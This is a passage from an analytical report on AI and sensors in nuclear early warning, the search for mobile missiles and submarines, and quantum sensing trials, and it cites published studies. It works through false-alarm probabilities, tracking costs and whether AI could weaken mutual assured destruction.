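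The closest civilian task to combining missile-warning sensors is matching a ship's radar echo with the identification signal it broadcasts. *NavEYE* (2026) states that deep learning represents such data better than statistical methods do, but needs a lot of labelled data and computing power, which makes it hard to run in real time on a ship. A missile-warning centre can afford the computers but has no recordings of a full attack to label.

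Some proposals for missile warning are more modest and do not need such recordings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the US company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software might compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past ones, or detect faulty sensors from their strange readings. Detecting faulty sensors is especially useful because a fusion system that relies on a broken sensor will spread that sensor's errors.

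However, fusion software cannot use a network's confidence score as the probability of an attack, because nearly all the candidates that the Missouri network scored at 99 per cent confidence were false. Before combining a score with other evidence, developers have to find out how often the network gives that score to something harmless.

### What one alarm means

Bayes' rule shows how far a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is:

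odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if there is an attack, divided by the chance of getting it if there is none.

Suppose a warning system reviews 1,000 suspicious events a year and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The chance that any one event is an attack is then 1 in 10 million. Suppose a sensor raises the alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless events, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.001, or 990. After an alarm, the odds of an attack are 990 × 1/10,000,000, or about 1 to 10,000.

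Counting alarms gives the same answer. The sensor raises about one false alarm a year and would raise one true alarm about every 10,000 years. It is excellent by the standards of published image and sound tests, but almost all its alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

The detection rate has little effect on this result. If the sensor caught only half of all attacks, the odds after an alarm would roughly halve, whereas ten times as many false alarms would cut them by a factor of ten. This is fortunate, because the false alarm rate is the one that developers can measure. (A sensor that missed half of all attacks would be a serious problem for other reasons.)

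### A second sensor, with and without shared errors

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. When both raise the alarm, the odds of an attack are 990 × 990 × 1/10,000,000, or about 1 to 10, a probability of 9 per cent. Both sensors would be wrong about the same event only once in 1,000 years on average. If both must agree before an alarm counts, they still detect 98 per cent of attacks.

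Durrant-Whyte's independence condition is that the two reports have nothing in common except the presence or absence of a missile. Good sensors should still agree about a real missile, because both are responding to it. Once we know whether a missile is there, knowing one sensor's error does not help predict the other's.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the events that cause false alarms in the first sensor also cause them in the second, rather than 0.1 per cent. The second alarm's likelihood ratio is then only 0.99/0.1, or 9.9, and the chance of an attack after both alarms is about 0.1 per cent.

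| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also fool the second | Joint false alarms, on average | Chance that a joint alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | One in 1,000 years | 9% |
| 1% | One in 100 years | 1% |
| 10% | One in 10 years | 0.1% |
| 100% | One a year | 0.01% |

Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because the second sensor's overall false alarm rate could be 0.1 per cent in each of the first three rows. In the last row, the second sensor adds nothing.

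Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would start a nuclear war after misreading a false alarm. They used a Poisson process, a standard model of events that happen at random at a steady average rate. In the invented example, the same process gives a 3 per cent chance of at least one joint false alarm in thirty years if the sensors are independent, and a 95 per cent chance if they share a tenth of their errors.

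Assuming independence is practical because it greatly reduces the number of probabilities engineers must specify. Ten sensors that can each give three different reports have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of reports. Engineers who assume independence need only 30 probabilities for an attack and 30 for no attack, instead of one for every combination in each case.

But two trackers that use independent sensors can still make related errors in estimating a target's position, as Bar-Shalom warns in *Target Tracking and Data Fusion*. If both assume a smooth flight path, for instance, both will be wrong when the missile manoeuvres.

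Machine learning could introduce more of these shared errors. Suppose developers put new software behind both sensors and cut each one's false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent. Suppose also that, because they trained both models on the same simulated attacks or adapted both from the same foundation model, half of the events that still fool one also fool the other. The likelihood ratios are then 9,900 for the first alarm and 1.98 for the second, and the chance that a joint alarm means an attack is 0.2 per cent. If the old sensors were independent, the pair would now raise a joint false alarm every 20 years instead of every 1,000, even though each sensor alone raises fewer false alarms than before.

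The figure of one half is a guess, and good developers would try to reduce it by giving the two models different training data and designs. They could also measure the overlap by running both sensors' software on the same past events, with thresholds low enough to produce plenty of false alarms, and counting how many events falsely triggered both. The result might change at the higher thresholds used in practice, but it would be better than assuming independence.

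*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) suggests a cautious rule for sources that may share errors, treating dependent sources as one source. Under this rule, the 300 or more sensors that feed Pathfinder would count as far fewer than 300 independent sources. The paper's model also updates how far to trust a source as its reports come in. If an analyst learns that a source is unreliable, the model recalculates everything from that source's first report onward. A warning centre that discovered a flaw in widely shared software would have to recalculate in the same way.

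### Infrared and radar

The United States requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor because sensors with independent errors are less likely to give a false alarm at the same time. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this confirmation as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. It discusses the rule because China is developing the ability to launch on warning and will face the same danger of false alarms.

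The physics behind the rule is sound, because sunlight that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite returns no radar echo, and an old satellite that shows up on radar has no plume. For mistakes of this kind, the overlap between infrared and radar is probably close to the top row of the table. Two infrared satellites would not do as well, because some sources of heat on the ground would cause false alarms on both. The "stereo" coverage that STRATCOM asks for, in which two satellites see the same plume from different angles, does locate the missile much more accurately.

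Both sensors would correctly report a real rocket that is not part of an attack, so their agreement doesn't show whether it is hostile. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms came from test missiles, space launches and other countries' wars, the overlap would be at least a tenth, however different the sensors were. The radar still helps, because its track shows where the missile will land, which rules out most harmless launches. Agahi argues that judging the threat from the rest takes an understanding of the political and military situation, which AI may lack.

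Computers and people at the warning centres later combine the two kinds of data, and a fault there can affect both. A radar operator who already knows about the satellite's alarm may be quicker to see a missile in a doubtful echo, so an error by the satellite could lead to a second error at the radar. According to Hayes, the same infrared satellites and control station serve both strategic warning and the regional system that warns troops of shorter-range missiles, so a failure could affect both systems.

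Coverage is incomplete too. STRATCOM's instruction gives an infrared or radar system its top rating, green, if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area. If both systems are rated green, up to half of the area could in principle be covered by only one kind of sensor, though the real gaps are probably much smaller.

The rule therefore protects well against the errors of individual sensors, but much less against errors of interpretation or faults in shared equipment. If developers use machine learning to interpret the data from both sensors, it would help to keep the two models as separate as the physical principles the sensors rely on.

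### An unknown base rate

All these figures depend on the yearly chance of a nuclear attack, which nobody knows. *What Are the Odds* (2013) argues that classical statistics can't estimate it, because there has been no nuclear war to count. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett try to build up the total probability from 14 scenarios in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, and remark that scholars have paid the question little attention.

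History sets only a loose limit on the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. The country has gone 77 years without one since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the yearly chance had been constant, this record would rule out values above about 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (3/77 ≈ 0.04), but it would not help to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

The base rate of attack also changes. In a crisis, an attack might be as likely in a week as it normally is in a century. The table shows how the answer changes with the base rate if the sensors stay the same.

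| Chance of attack | Suspicious events in that time | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 in a year | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 in a year | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 in a year | 1,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 in a week | 20 | 33% | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 in a week | 200 | 5% | 98% | 33% |

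Two independent alarms multiply the odds of an attack by about a million, and two alarms that share a tenth of their errors multiply them by about 10,000. These likelihood ratios do not depend on the base rate, which is estimated before either sensor reports. The probability of an attack after the alarms does depend on that estimate, so the same two alarms could mean almost certain war or almost certain error. The objection is therefore correct that no single figure for this probability can be trusted.

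The last two rows differ only in the number of suspicious events. A crisis that involves a regional war brings many more launches and therefore more opportunities for error, which partly offsets the higher chance of attack. The sensors may also make errors more often, because the enemy may jam them and the crews will be tired. Some safeguards can lapse as well. In peacetime, operators in the US regional system have to take two separate actions to release a warning, but Hayes notes that a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

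A second sensor that detects nothing is also informative. In the fourth row, the chance of attack is 33 per cent after the satellite's alarm alone, but falls to about 0.5 per cent if a working radar with a clear view then detects nothing. This is true whether or not the sensors share a tenth of their errors, so shared errors weaken a confirmation far more than they weaken a denial. The drop is a strong argument for waiting for the radar, even in a crisis. The argument fails if the radar is broken or jammed, because it could then miss a real attack.

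Blum and Paté-Cornell found useful evidence of this kind in the days before Pearl Harbor. US listeners last picked up radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers on 26 November 1941, and afterwards sent reports such as "No indications of any movement". But the silence was informative, because a fleet on its way to attack Hawaii was much more likely to keep its radios off than one in the Japanese-held islands, where heavy radio traffic was normal. An Army analysis that July had listed five places Japan might try to seize, but not Hawaii. An analyst who gives a possibility zero probability cannot learn from later evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

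A low base rate can therefore be dangerous too. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that a watch officer who thinks a surprise attack unlikely will look for harmless explanations, and that an adversary could exploit this. Software with a fixed peacetime base rate would have the same weakness. If operators could raise the rate in a crisis, they would be making the most important judgement in the calculation, probably under pressure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls such probabilities "fuzzy" and asks how decision-makers should handle uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. One reasonable answer is for the software to show results for several base rates, as in the table, instead of a single percentage.

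The probability of attack needed to justify a response depends on the response. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst weighs the harm from a false alert against the harm from a late one, and an attack with a fairly low probability can justify an alert if it would do enough damage. On that reasoning, a 9 per cent chance of nuclear attack is ample reason to wake the president, but a retaliatory launch at that probability would be a mistake ten times out of eleven. The threshold for putting bombers on alert falls somewhere in between. Doing so causes little direct harm if the alarm is false, but the other side may see the bombers moving and raise its own estimate of the chance of attack.

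## Simulations of the search for mobile missiles and submarines

Combining sensors can make a report of a missile launcher's position more reliable, but even a correct report starts to go out of date when the launcher drives away. Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on lorries, and several states keep nuclear missiles on submarines. Nobody has tried to destroy such a force, so researchers estimate the chances of success with simulations and calculations. These show how the outcome changes when a launcher moves faster or satellites pass more often, but they are much less reliable as predictions because researchers have to guess what secret sensors can do and how well crews would hide.

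### Losing a launcher after finding it

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction. After t hours it could be anywhere in a circle of π(40t)² square kilometres. That is about 314 after 15 minutes and 1,257 after 30, so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

The relevant delay is the time between the last sighting of a launcher and the arrival of a weapon. Because a disarming strike has to hit all the launchers at about the same time, it would have to rely on some sightings from almost a full satellite gap earlier. If satellites pass every 24 minutes, analysis and approval take 10 minutes and the missile flies for 20, the oldest sightings are 54 minutes old when the warheads arrive. A launcher last seen that long ago could be anywhere in about 4,070 square kilometres. Software that cut analysis and approval to one minute would reduce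 the area to about 2,830 square kilometres, which is nearly a third less but still larger than Luxembourg. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect machine learning to help locate and track launchers in principle, but warn that a disarming strike needs the results in real time.

Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area to search. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li Bin, 2007) puts the average density of standard roads in China at 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, so the 1,257-square-kilometre circle would contain about 214 kilometres of road. On a single mountain road, the launcher could be at most 20 kilometres away in either direction. A dense road network, or ground firm enough for the launcher to leave the road, increases the search area towards the full circle.

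Cover and traffic make it hard to keep following a launcher. When it passes behind a hill, through a tunnel or across a busy junction, the software has to pick out the same vehicle again on the other side. Because one wrong choice means following the wrong vehicle, software that chose correctly 95 per cent of the time would have only a 36 per cent chance of still following the launcher after 20 interruptions (0.95²⁰).

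### Twenty launchers in China

Li, an arms control researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, assumed that the United States had already located 20 DF-31s, Chinese missiles that travel on 18-metre lorries. The lorries would have 14 minutes to drive before warheads from US submarines arrived. Li then calculated how many warheads it would take to cover all the road that one lorry could have reached. At 20 km/h, it would take 2 to 4 warheads, depending on how dense the roads were. At 40 km/h it would take 8 to 16, and at 90 km/h, a speed Li considered technically challenging, 40 to 80.

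Even at 80 warheads per launcher, attacking twenty launchers would take 1,600 warheads, and US submarines carried 1,632 of the type used in the calculation. Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect such a small force once an enemy had found it. This result depends heavily on the number of launchers. Attacking a hundred launchers moving at 40 km/h would take 800 to 1,600 warheads, and China has greatly expanded its missile force since 2007.

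Li then examined whether the United States could find the launchers with a planned system of 21 radar satellites. They would orbit at 1,000 kilometres and detect a launcher up to 2,800 kilometres away. Such a radar picks out moving vehicles by the Doppler effect, a slight change in the frequency of an echo from an approaching or receding object. A launcher driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight produces almost no change, so the radar could lose it for up to 100 seconds, long enough to confuse it with other vehicles at a busy junction.

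Buildings, hills and trees also block the view. On a street lined with three-storey buildings, the satellite would need to be at least 51 degrees above the horizon to have a clear view, but above 70 degrees the strong echo from the ground would swamp the signal. That leaves about a quarter of the angles from which the radar could otherwise detect the launcher. Trees on both sides of the road leave almost none.

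China could also make the lorries reflect less radar. An object's radar cross-section, given in square metres, measures how strongly it reflects radar. A smaller cross-section shortens the range at which each satellite can detect a lorry, so the same coverage takes more satellites.

| Radar cross-section (m²) | Detection range (km) | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,800 | 21 |
| 2 | 1,970 | 50 |
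| 0.2 | 1,310 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1,033 | 2,139 |

The last row probably overstates the satellites' performance. With a range of 1,033 kilometres from an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, each would cover only the ground almost directly beneath it, where Li says the radar cannot detect moving vehicles. But 0.01 square metres is a theoretical limit, and an 18-metre, flat-sided, box-shaped vehicle might be easy to recognise in an ordinary photograph.

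In this part of the study, Li assumed conditions that gave the crews many advantages. They moved in peacetime, in cloudy weather, at 20 km/h and on routes chosen for their cover. Li reasoned that China needed only to relocate a few missiles occasionally to leave an enemy unsure where they were. The calculation is less informative about crews who have to leave their bases in a hurry, with drones overhead.

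### Roads and drones in North Korea

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) modelled a wartime search of that kind and reached a much more worrying conclusion. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities.) They chose North Korea, which has about one-eightieth of China's area, and assumed that its launchers would stay in hardened shelters until a conflict began.

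They built a digital map of the country's roads and calculated which stretches a radar satellite could observe from each point in its orbit. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres to either side of the Korean peninsula had a clear line of sight to an average of 90 per cent of the roads, and each satellite made about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies shared all their military radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. At 40 km/h a launcher could travel 16 kilometres in that time, enough to reach another shelter if there was one nearby and the crew knew the satellites' schedule.

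Lieber and Press then added drones. Four of them circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with a sensor range of 50 kilometres and five minutes to fly towards a suspicious vehicle, could inspect 84 per cent. The two groups together covered 97 per cent.

These percentages measure how much road is visible, not the chance of finding a launcher. Crews would prefer the 3 per cent of road that is not visible, or would stay in a tunnel. Lieber and Press reply that avoiding visible roads confines launchers to a smaller area, where other sensors can concentrate. Their argument is convincing for launchers that have to keep moving, but less so for those that can wait under cover.

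The figures also leave out the work of sorting launchers from other traffic. According to Lieber and Press, a radar satellite can show that a moving vehicle is the size of a truck, but another sensor then has to identify it. If the satellites reported 2,000 such vehicles and each of the four inner drones needed five minutes to check one, checking them all would take about 42 hours. If machine learning could rule out 95 per cent of the vehicles from the radar data, the drones would finish in about two hours. AI could multiply the value of the same sensors most in this kind of work. But the software would have to recognise launchers under unfamiliar conditions, where the networks in Shaya's radar tests did badly.

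The drones would also have to survive, but Lieber and Press acknowledge that even stealthy ones are vulnerable to air defences and that Russia and China are improving their anti-satellite weapons. Their model is therefore more persuasive for a small state with weak defences than for a large, well-defended one.

### The price of constant coverage

Radar matters so much in these models because ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that the two coincide for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. They checked the 2021 weather at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once in 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

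For radar, they draw on a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office. It found that 21 large satellites could follow fairly fast-moving vehicles for 40 to 67 per cent of the time under the most optimistic assumptions. The satellites could cover a given area for only 20 to 40 per cent of the time when taking pictures sharp enough to show one-metre details. Raising that to 75 per cent would take 88 satellites, or 300 to show 10-centimetre details. Each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

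Small radar satellites now cost far less. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large one could. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The saving on radar coverage is much smaller than the price of one small satellite suggests. The greater advantage of small satellites is that a hundred of them can be spread out, which shortens the gaps between passes and makes the system harder to destroy.

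A more detailed simulation supports the view that tracking is possible but expensive. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald ran satellite constellations through a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a scenario many times with random variations and counts the outcomes. The simulation also modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher and the warheads needed to cover it. A workable system needed at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could defeat it with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other researchers underestimate how well launchers can survive because they implicitly assume that the crews operate them badly.

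Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to a few assumptions that governments could test.

| Result | Assumption it depends on most | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Li: satellites lose the launchers | Crews can choose slow, sheltered routes | Radar tracks of test lorries, compared with their true positions |
| Lieber and Press: drones can cover 97 per cent of roads | Drones survive and can pick out launchers in traffic | Losses against modern air defences, and error rates with decoys present |
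| MacDonald: cheap countermeasures defeat the satellites | Crews use them consistently | Records of how crews behave in long exercises |

Even a government that ran all these tests on its own lorries would learn only part of the answer. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an adversary may not reveal all its countermeasures in peacetime, and that there is unlikely to be time to learn from mistakes in the run-up to a nuclear war.

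### Searching an ocean

A submarine on patrol moves more slowly than a mobile missile launcher but has a far larger area to move in. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the search covers tens of millions of square miles and that seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers must rely mainly on low-frequency sound, he said, but the ocean distorts it and growing ship traffic adds background noise.

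The number of sensors needed to search an area depends on their detection range, which in turn depends on noise. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada. A fixed sensor with a detection range of R kilometres covers πR² square kilometres, so covering the whole area would take at least 31,800 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, or about 1,300 with a range of 50 kilometres.

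If sound spreads out evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of the distance. Quadrupling the background noise, or cutting the submarine's own noise to a quarter, then halves the detection range and quadruples the number of sensors needed. Software that could recognise a submarine at a quarter of the previous signal-to-noise ratio would double the range and cut the number of sensors to a quarter. But real sound bends and reflects, so the range also changes with depth, season and place. A fair test would measure detection range and false alarms together, with a quiet submarine whose position the software's developers did not know.

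Moving sensors can search the same area with fewer devices, but they take longer. For a random search, a standard formula gives the chance of finding the target as 1 − e^(−S/A), where A is the whole area and S is the total area swept. A hundred underwater drones moving at 10 km/h with a detection range of 5 kilometres would sweep 10,000 square kilometres an hour. After 30 days, they would have a 51 per cent chance of detecting a particular submarine at least once. If there were ten submarines, the chance of detecting all of them would be about 0.1 per cent, and many of those detections would be weeks old. Even at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres a day after its last detection.

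A navy can avoid most of this search by waiting where submarines have to pass. The United States did so in the Cold War, when Soviet submarines could reach the open Atlantic only through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American hydrophones on the seabed sent recordings to computers on shore, which picked out the faint sounds of submarines and directed aircraft and attack submarines towards them. According to Lieber and Press, US forces at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, from port to sea and back. The Soviet Union learned of the problem in the late 1960s and took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures.

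This history is the best evidence that missile submarines can lose their protection, but that loss depended heavily on noisy submarines and favourable geography. American submarines are much quieter and sail directly into two oceans, so the same methods would not work as well against them. Russia and China can use their own underwater sensors to protect submarines that stay close to home.

Some proposals would use radar satellites to look for the small surface waves that a moving submarine can raise. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When a satellite scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine would raise no detectable waves. The method therefore depends on how deep and fast submarines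 travel, and a crew trying to hide has good reason to go deep and slow.

### Whether AI could end mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would end this mutual vulnerability. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) ask the same question in *Foreign Affairs*.

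Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that retaliatory forces are safe mainly because finding them all costs too much. If AI did most of the engineering, a leading country might be able to build military hardware by the mid-2030s for a tenth of the present cost, while its rivals still paid the full price. It could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to detect mobile launchers and submarine wakes, satellites that search the water with lasers, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space would destroy the few missiles that survived an attack. The United States already plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

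This is a serious argument because it doesn't require any single sensor to make the oceans transparent. A brief detection from space could be enough if a drone were close by to take over, and machine learning could combine many weak signals. The interceptors would also make it less necessary to find everything, which is usually the attacker's hardest problem.

Pimpale's own figures cast doubt on the tenfold saving, however. At two public launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both, 31 to 51 per cent of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale points out that production includes a good deal of office work and that some components are expensive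 mainly because companies make so few of them. Savings on that scale are possible, but the accounts of two companies do not establish them. Prices for large orders of AI-designed satellites would be better evidence.

The loss of light in seawater also limits how well lasers can detect submarines, however much is spent. Pimpale writes that some lasers can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. If each metre of very clear water removed 3 per cent of the light, only about five millionths would survive the 400-metre round trip, before allowing for light the hull failed to reflect. More satellites would provide more attempts at detection but would not reduce this loss.

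The defender would also adapt. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the systems for finding them as evolving together. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked identical to an ordinary goods lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. They add that generative AI could imitate a launcher's radio signals, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. At sea, a loudspeaker playing recordings of a submarine can act as a decoy.

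Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, develops this idea in the 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, arguing that AI may thicken the fog of war because it also helps people deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. Weaknesses in current software support his argument. Horowitz and colleagues note that specially altered data can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and that an opponent who tampers with training data can make it learn the wrong patterns. Lieber and Press are less impressed by countermeasures, because they think the hunters usually have more money and that avoiding one sensor often exposes the hider to another. A submarine that stops communicating is harder to locate by radio, but it is also harder for its own government to command.

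The need for near-total success favours the defender more clearly. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying every one of 50 launchers and submarines, an attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each, assuming independent outcomes. Each launcher the defender adds raises that requirement. Winter-Levy points out that one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. But the outcomes may not be independent. A stolen code or a flaw in one type of engine could expose a whole fleet, and Lieber and Press warn that a state relying on concealment might not know it had lost its protection.

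Winter-Levy does not rule out a sudden breakthrough that briefly leaves one side exposed, but thinks an attacker would still need to find the submarines and mobile launchers and hit the silos, all at once. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon. Both arguments are strong for the near future but weaker against Pimpale's scenario, in which the leading country has years to build several systems and test them together while its rival falls further behind. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

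States may react long before anyone knows whether AI can make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. Pimpale expects a country that fears for its forces to build more weapons, rely more on launching at the first warning, or try to sabotage its rival's AI. Horowitz and colleagues think such a country would also be more willing to accept risky automation in its own nuclear forces. In her 2021 article *The Standstill Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated the New START treaty with Russia, urged governments to consider their options before second-strike forces become vulnerable.

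Countries could agree to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would accept such limits, because only its rival would benefit. Li's study suggests a reason why it might. If China believes it can hide its missiles, it can move them without their warheads and keep the warheads somewhere safer. If it believes the United States can follow every lorry, it may move the missiles with their warheads attached, which would increase the risk of an accident or theft whether or not the satellites could actually track them.

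## Field trials of quantum sensors and why they need AI

The best public results for quantum sensors so far are in navigation, where they have helped aircraft and ships work out their positions without satellites. Some analysts also expect them to find submarines that sonar cannot detect. In both tasks, software has to pick a faint signal out of much stronger interference. Finding a submarine is harder because its magnetic signal, even from a kilometre away, may be hundreds or thousands of times weaker than the one used for navigation.

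### How the sensors measure

An atomic magnetometer measures a magnetic field by its effect on atoms, often rubidium or helium, in a small glass cell. The atoms behave like tiny magnets whose axes circle around the direction of the field, and a stronger field makes them circle faster. Laser light lines the atoms up and then shows how fast they circle. Atoms of one common type of rubidium circle about seven times a second for each nanotesla (a billionth of a tesla), or about 350,000 times a second in the Earth's field of roughly 50,000 nanotesla. An aircraft can use the readings to navigate or to look for a submarine's steel hull.

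An atom interferometer cools a cloud of atoms almost to a standstill and lets it fall. One laser pulse splits each atom's quantum state between two paths, a second redirects the paths and a third recombines them. Gravity shifts the phase between the paths by

φ = kgT²

where k depends on the laser's wavelength, g is the acceleration and T is the time between pulses. With rubidium and pulses 20 milliseconds apart, a change of one millionth in gravity shifts the phase by about a hundredth of a cycle. The output repeats with every cycle, so many different accelerations give the same reading, and the device needs an ordinary accelerometer beside it to tell them apart. Interferometers could help submarines and missiles navigate.

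A gravity gradiometer compares how two clouds of atoms fall at different heights. Vibration affects both readings almost equally, so it mostly cancels out, leaving local differences in gravity such as those above a tunnel. The gradiometer's most obvious use in nuclear surveillance is to look for underground facilities and tunnels used to hide launchers.

In a Rydberg receiver, lasers excite atoms in a vapour until the outermost electron of each is so far from the nucleus that radio waves easily disturb it. The disturbance changes how much laser light passes through the vapour. Operators can retune the lasers to cover a very wide range of frequencies, whereas a metal antenna works best at frequencies that suit its size. The U.S. Army's *Quantum sensor breakthrough could transform Army battlefield signal detection* (2026) describes a Rydberg receiver built around a rubidium cell. Richardson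 (2025), in *See more, see further with C5ISR Center and Quantum Sensing*, lists communications, radio-spectrum monitoring and electronic warfare as possible uses. For nuclear surveillance, the targets would include radars, missile-test transmitters and command links.

An optical clock keeps a laser at a frequency that particular atoms absorb and counts the oscillations of the light. The light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, compared with about nine billion for the signal in a standard caesium clock, so the optical clock divides time much more finely. It could keep radars and command networks synchronised if an enemy jammed GPS. *Farseer*, a 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) for quantum surveillance sensors, says that precise timing makes sensor fusion possible. But not all fusion needs a quantum clock, since a clock error of a millisecond misplaces a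 long-range missile by only about 7 metres. Precise timing matters more when several stations locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches them, because radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond.

### Magnetic navigation in the air

An inertial navigation system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to calculate how far a vehicle has moved from a known starting point. It emits nothing and cannot be jammed, but small errors add up. Magnetic navigation corrects this drift with a map of the Earth's magnetic field. Rocks in the crust change the field by 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, and matching the pattern along a route to the map can show where the vehicle is.

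The Australian company Q-CTRL has published the most detailed trials. Its team drove a magnetometer around country roads in a van in November 2024, then flew more than 6,700 kilometres in a Cessna light aircraft in February 2025. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with those of an inertial system alone.

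| Vehicle and altitude | Magnetometer | Speed information | Distance (km) | Inertial error (m) | Magnetic navigation error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 3,600 feet | Inside | Airspeed | 365 | 19,313 | 515 |
| Aircraft, 3,600 feet | Inside | Full 3D velocity | 365 | 319 | 22 |
| Aircraft, 3,600 feet | Outside | Full 3D velocity | 420 | 5,125 | 112 |
| Aircraft, 16,000–18,000 feet | Outside | Airspeed | 580 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
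| Aircraft, 15,000–19,000 feet | Inside | Airspeed | 300 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Van | Inside | None | 18 | 1,200 | 180 |

The company's two best-known figures, an error of 22 metres and a 46-fold improvement, come from flights on which the system received its full three-dimensional velocity. Muradoğlu and colleagues say that an aircraft without satellite navigation would have only its own airspeed sensors. With airspeed alone, the error was between 515 metres and 2 kilometres, which is still accurate enough to bring an aircraft within sight of many landmarks.

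The 46-fold figure also depends on how large the inertial system's error was. On that flight, the magnetic error was five times larger than on the 22-metre flight, but the inertial error was sixteen times larger. Wind may explain some of the very large inertial errors on the other flights, because airspeed measures movement through the air, not over the ground. The errors in metres are therefore more informative than the ratios.

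All the routes were over land, where Australia has detailed magnetic maps. Muradoğlu and colleagues point out that magnetic variations are often smaller over water and that the public global maps cover the oceans poorly. In a later trial, in June 2026, DIU and the US company Honeywell addressed part of this problem by flying an Embraer 170 jet over the Pacific from the Seattle area to southern Alaska and back. After 4 hours and 23 minutes without GPS, magnetic navigation had reduced the position error by 89 per cent compared with ordinary backup methods, according to Harper (2026), in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation*. Officials gave no error in metres, but if the backup had drifted 10 kilometres, the remaining error would be 1.1 kilometres, which does not fit their description of "pinpoint accuracy". DIU and Honeywell planned to test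 the system next on a C-17, a large military transport.

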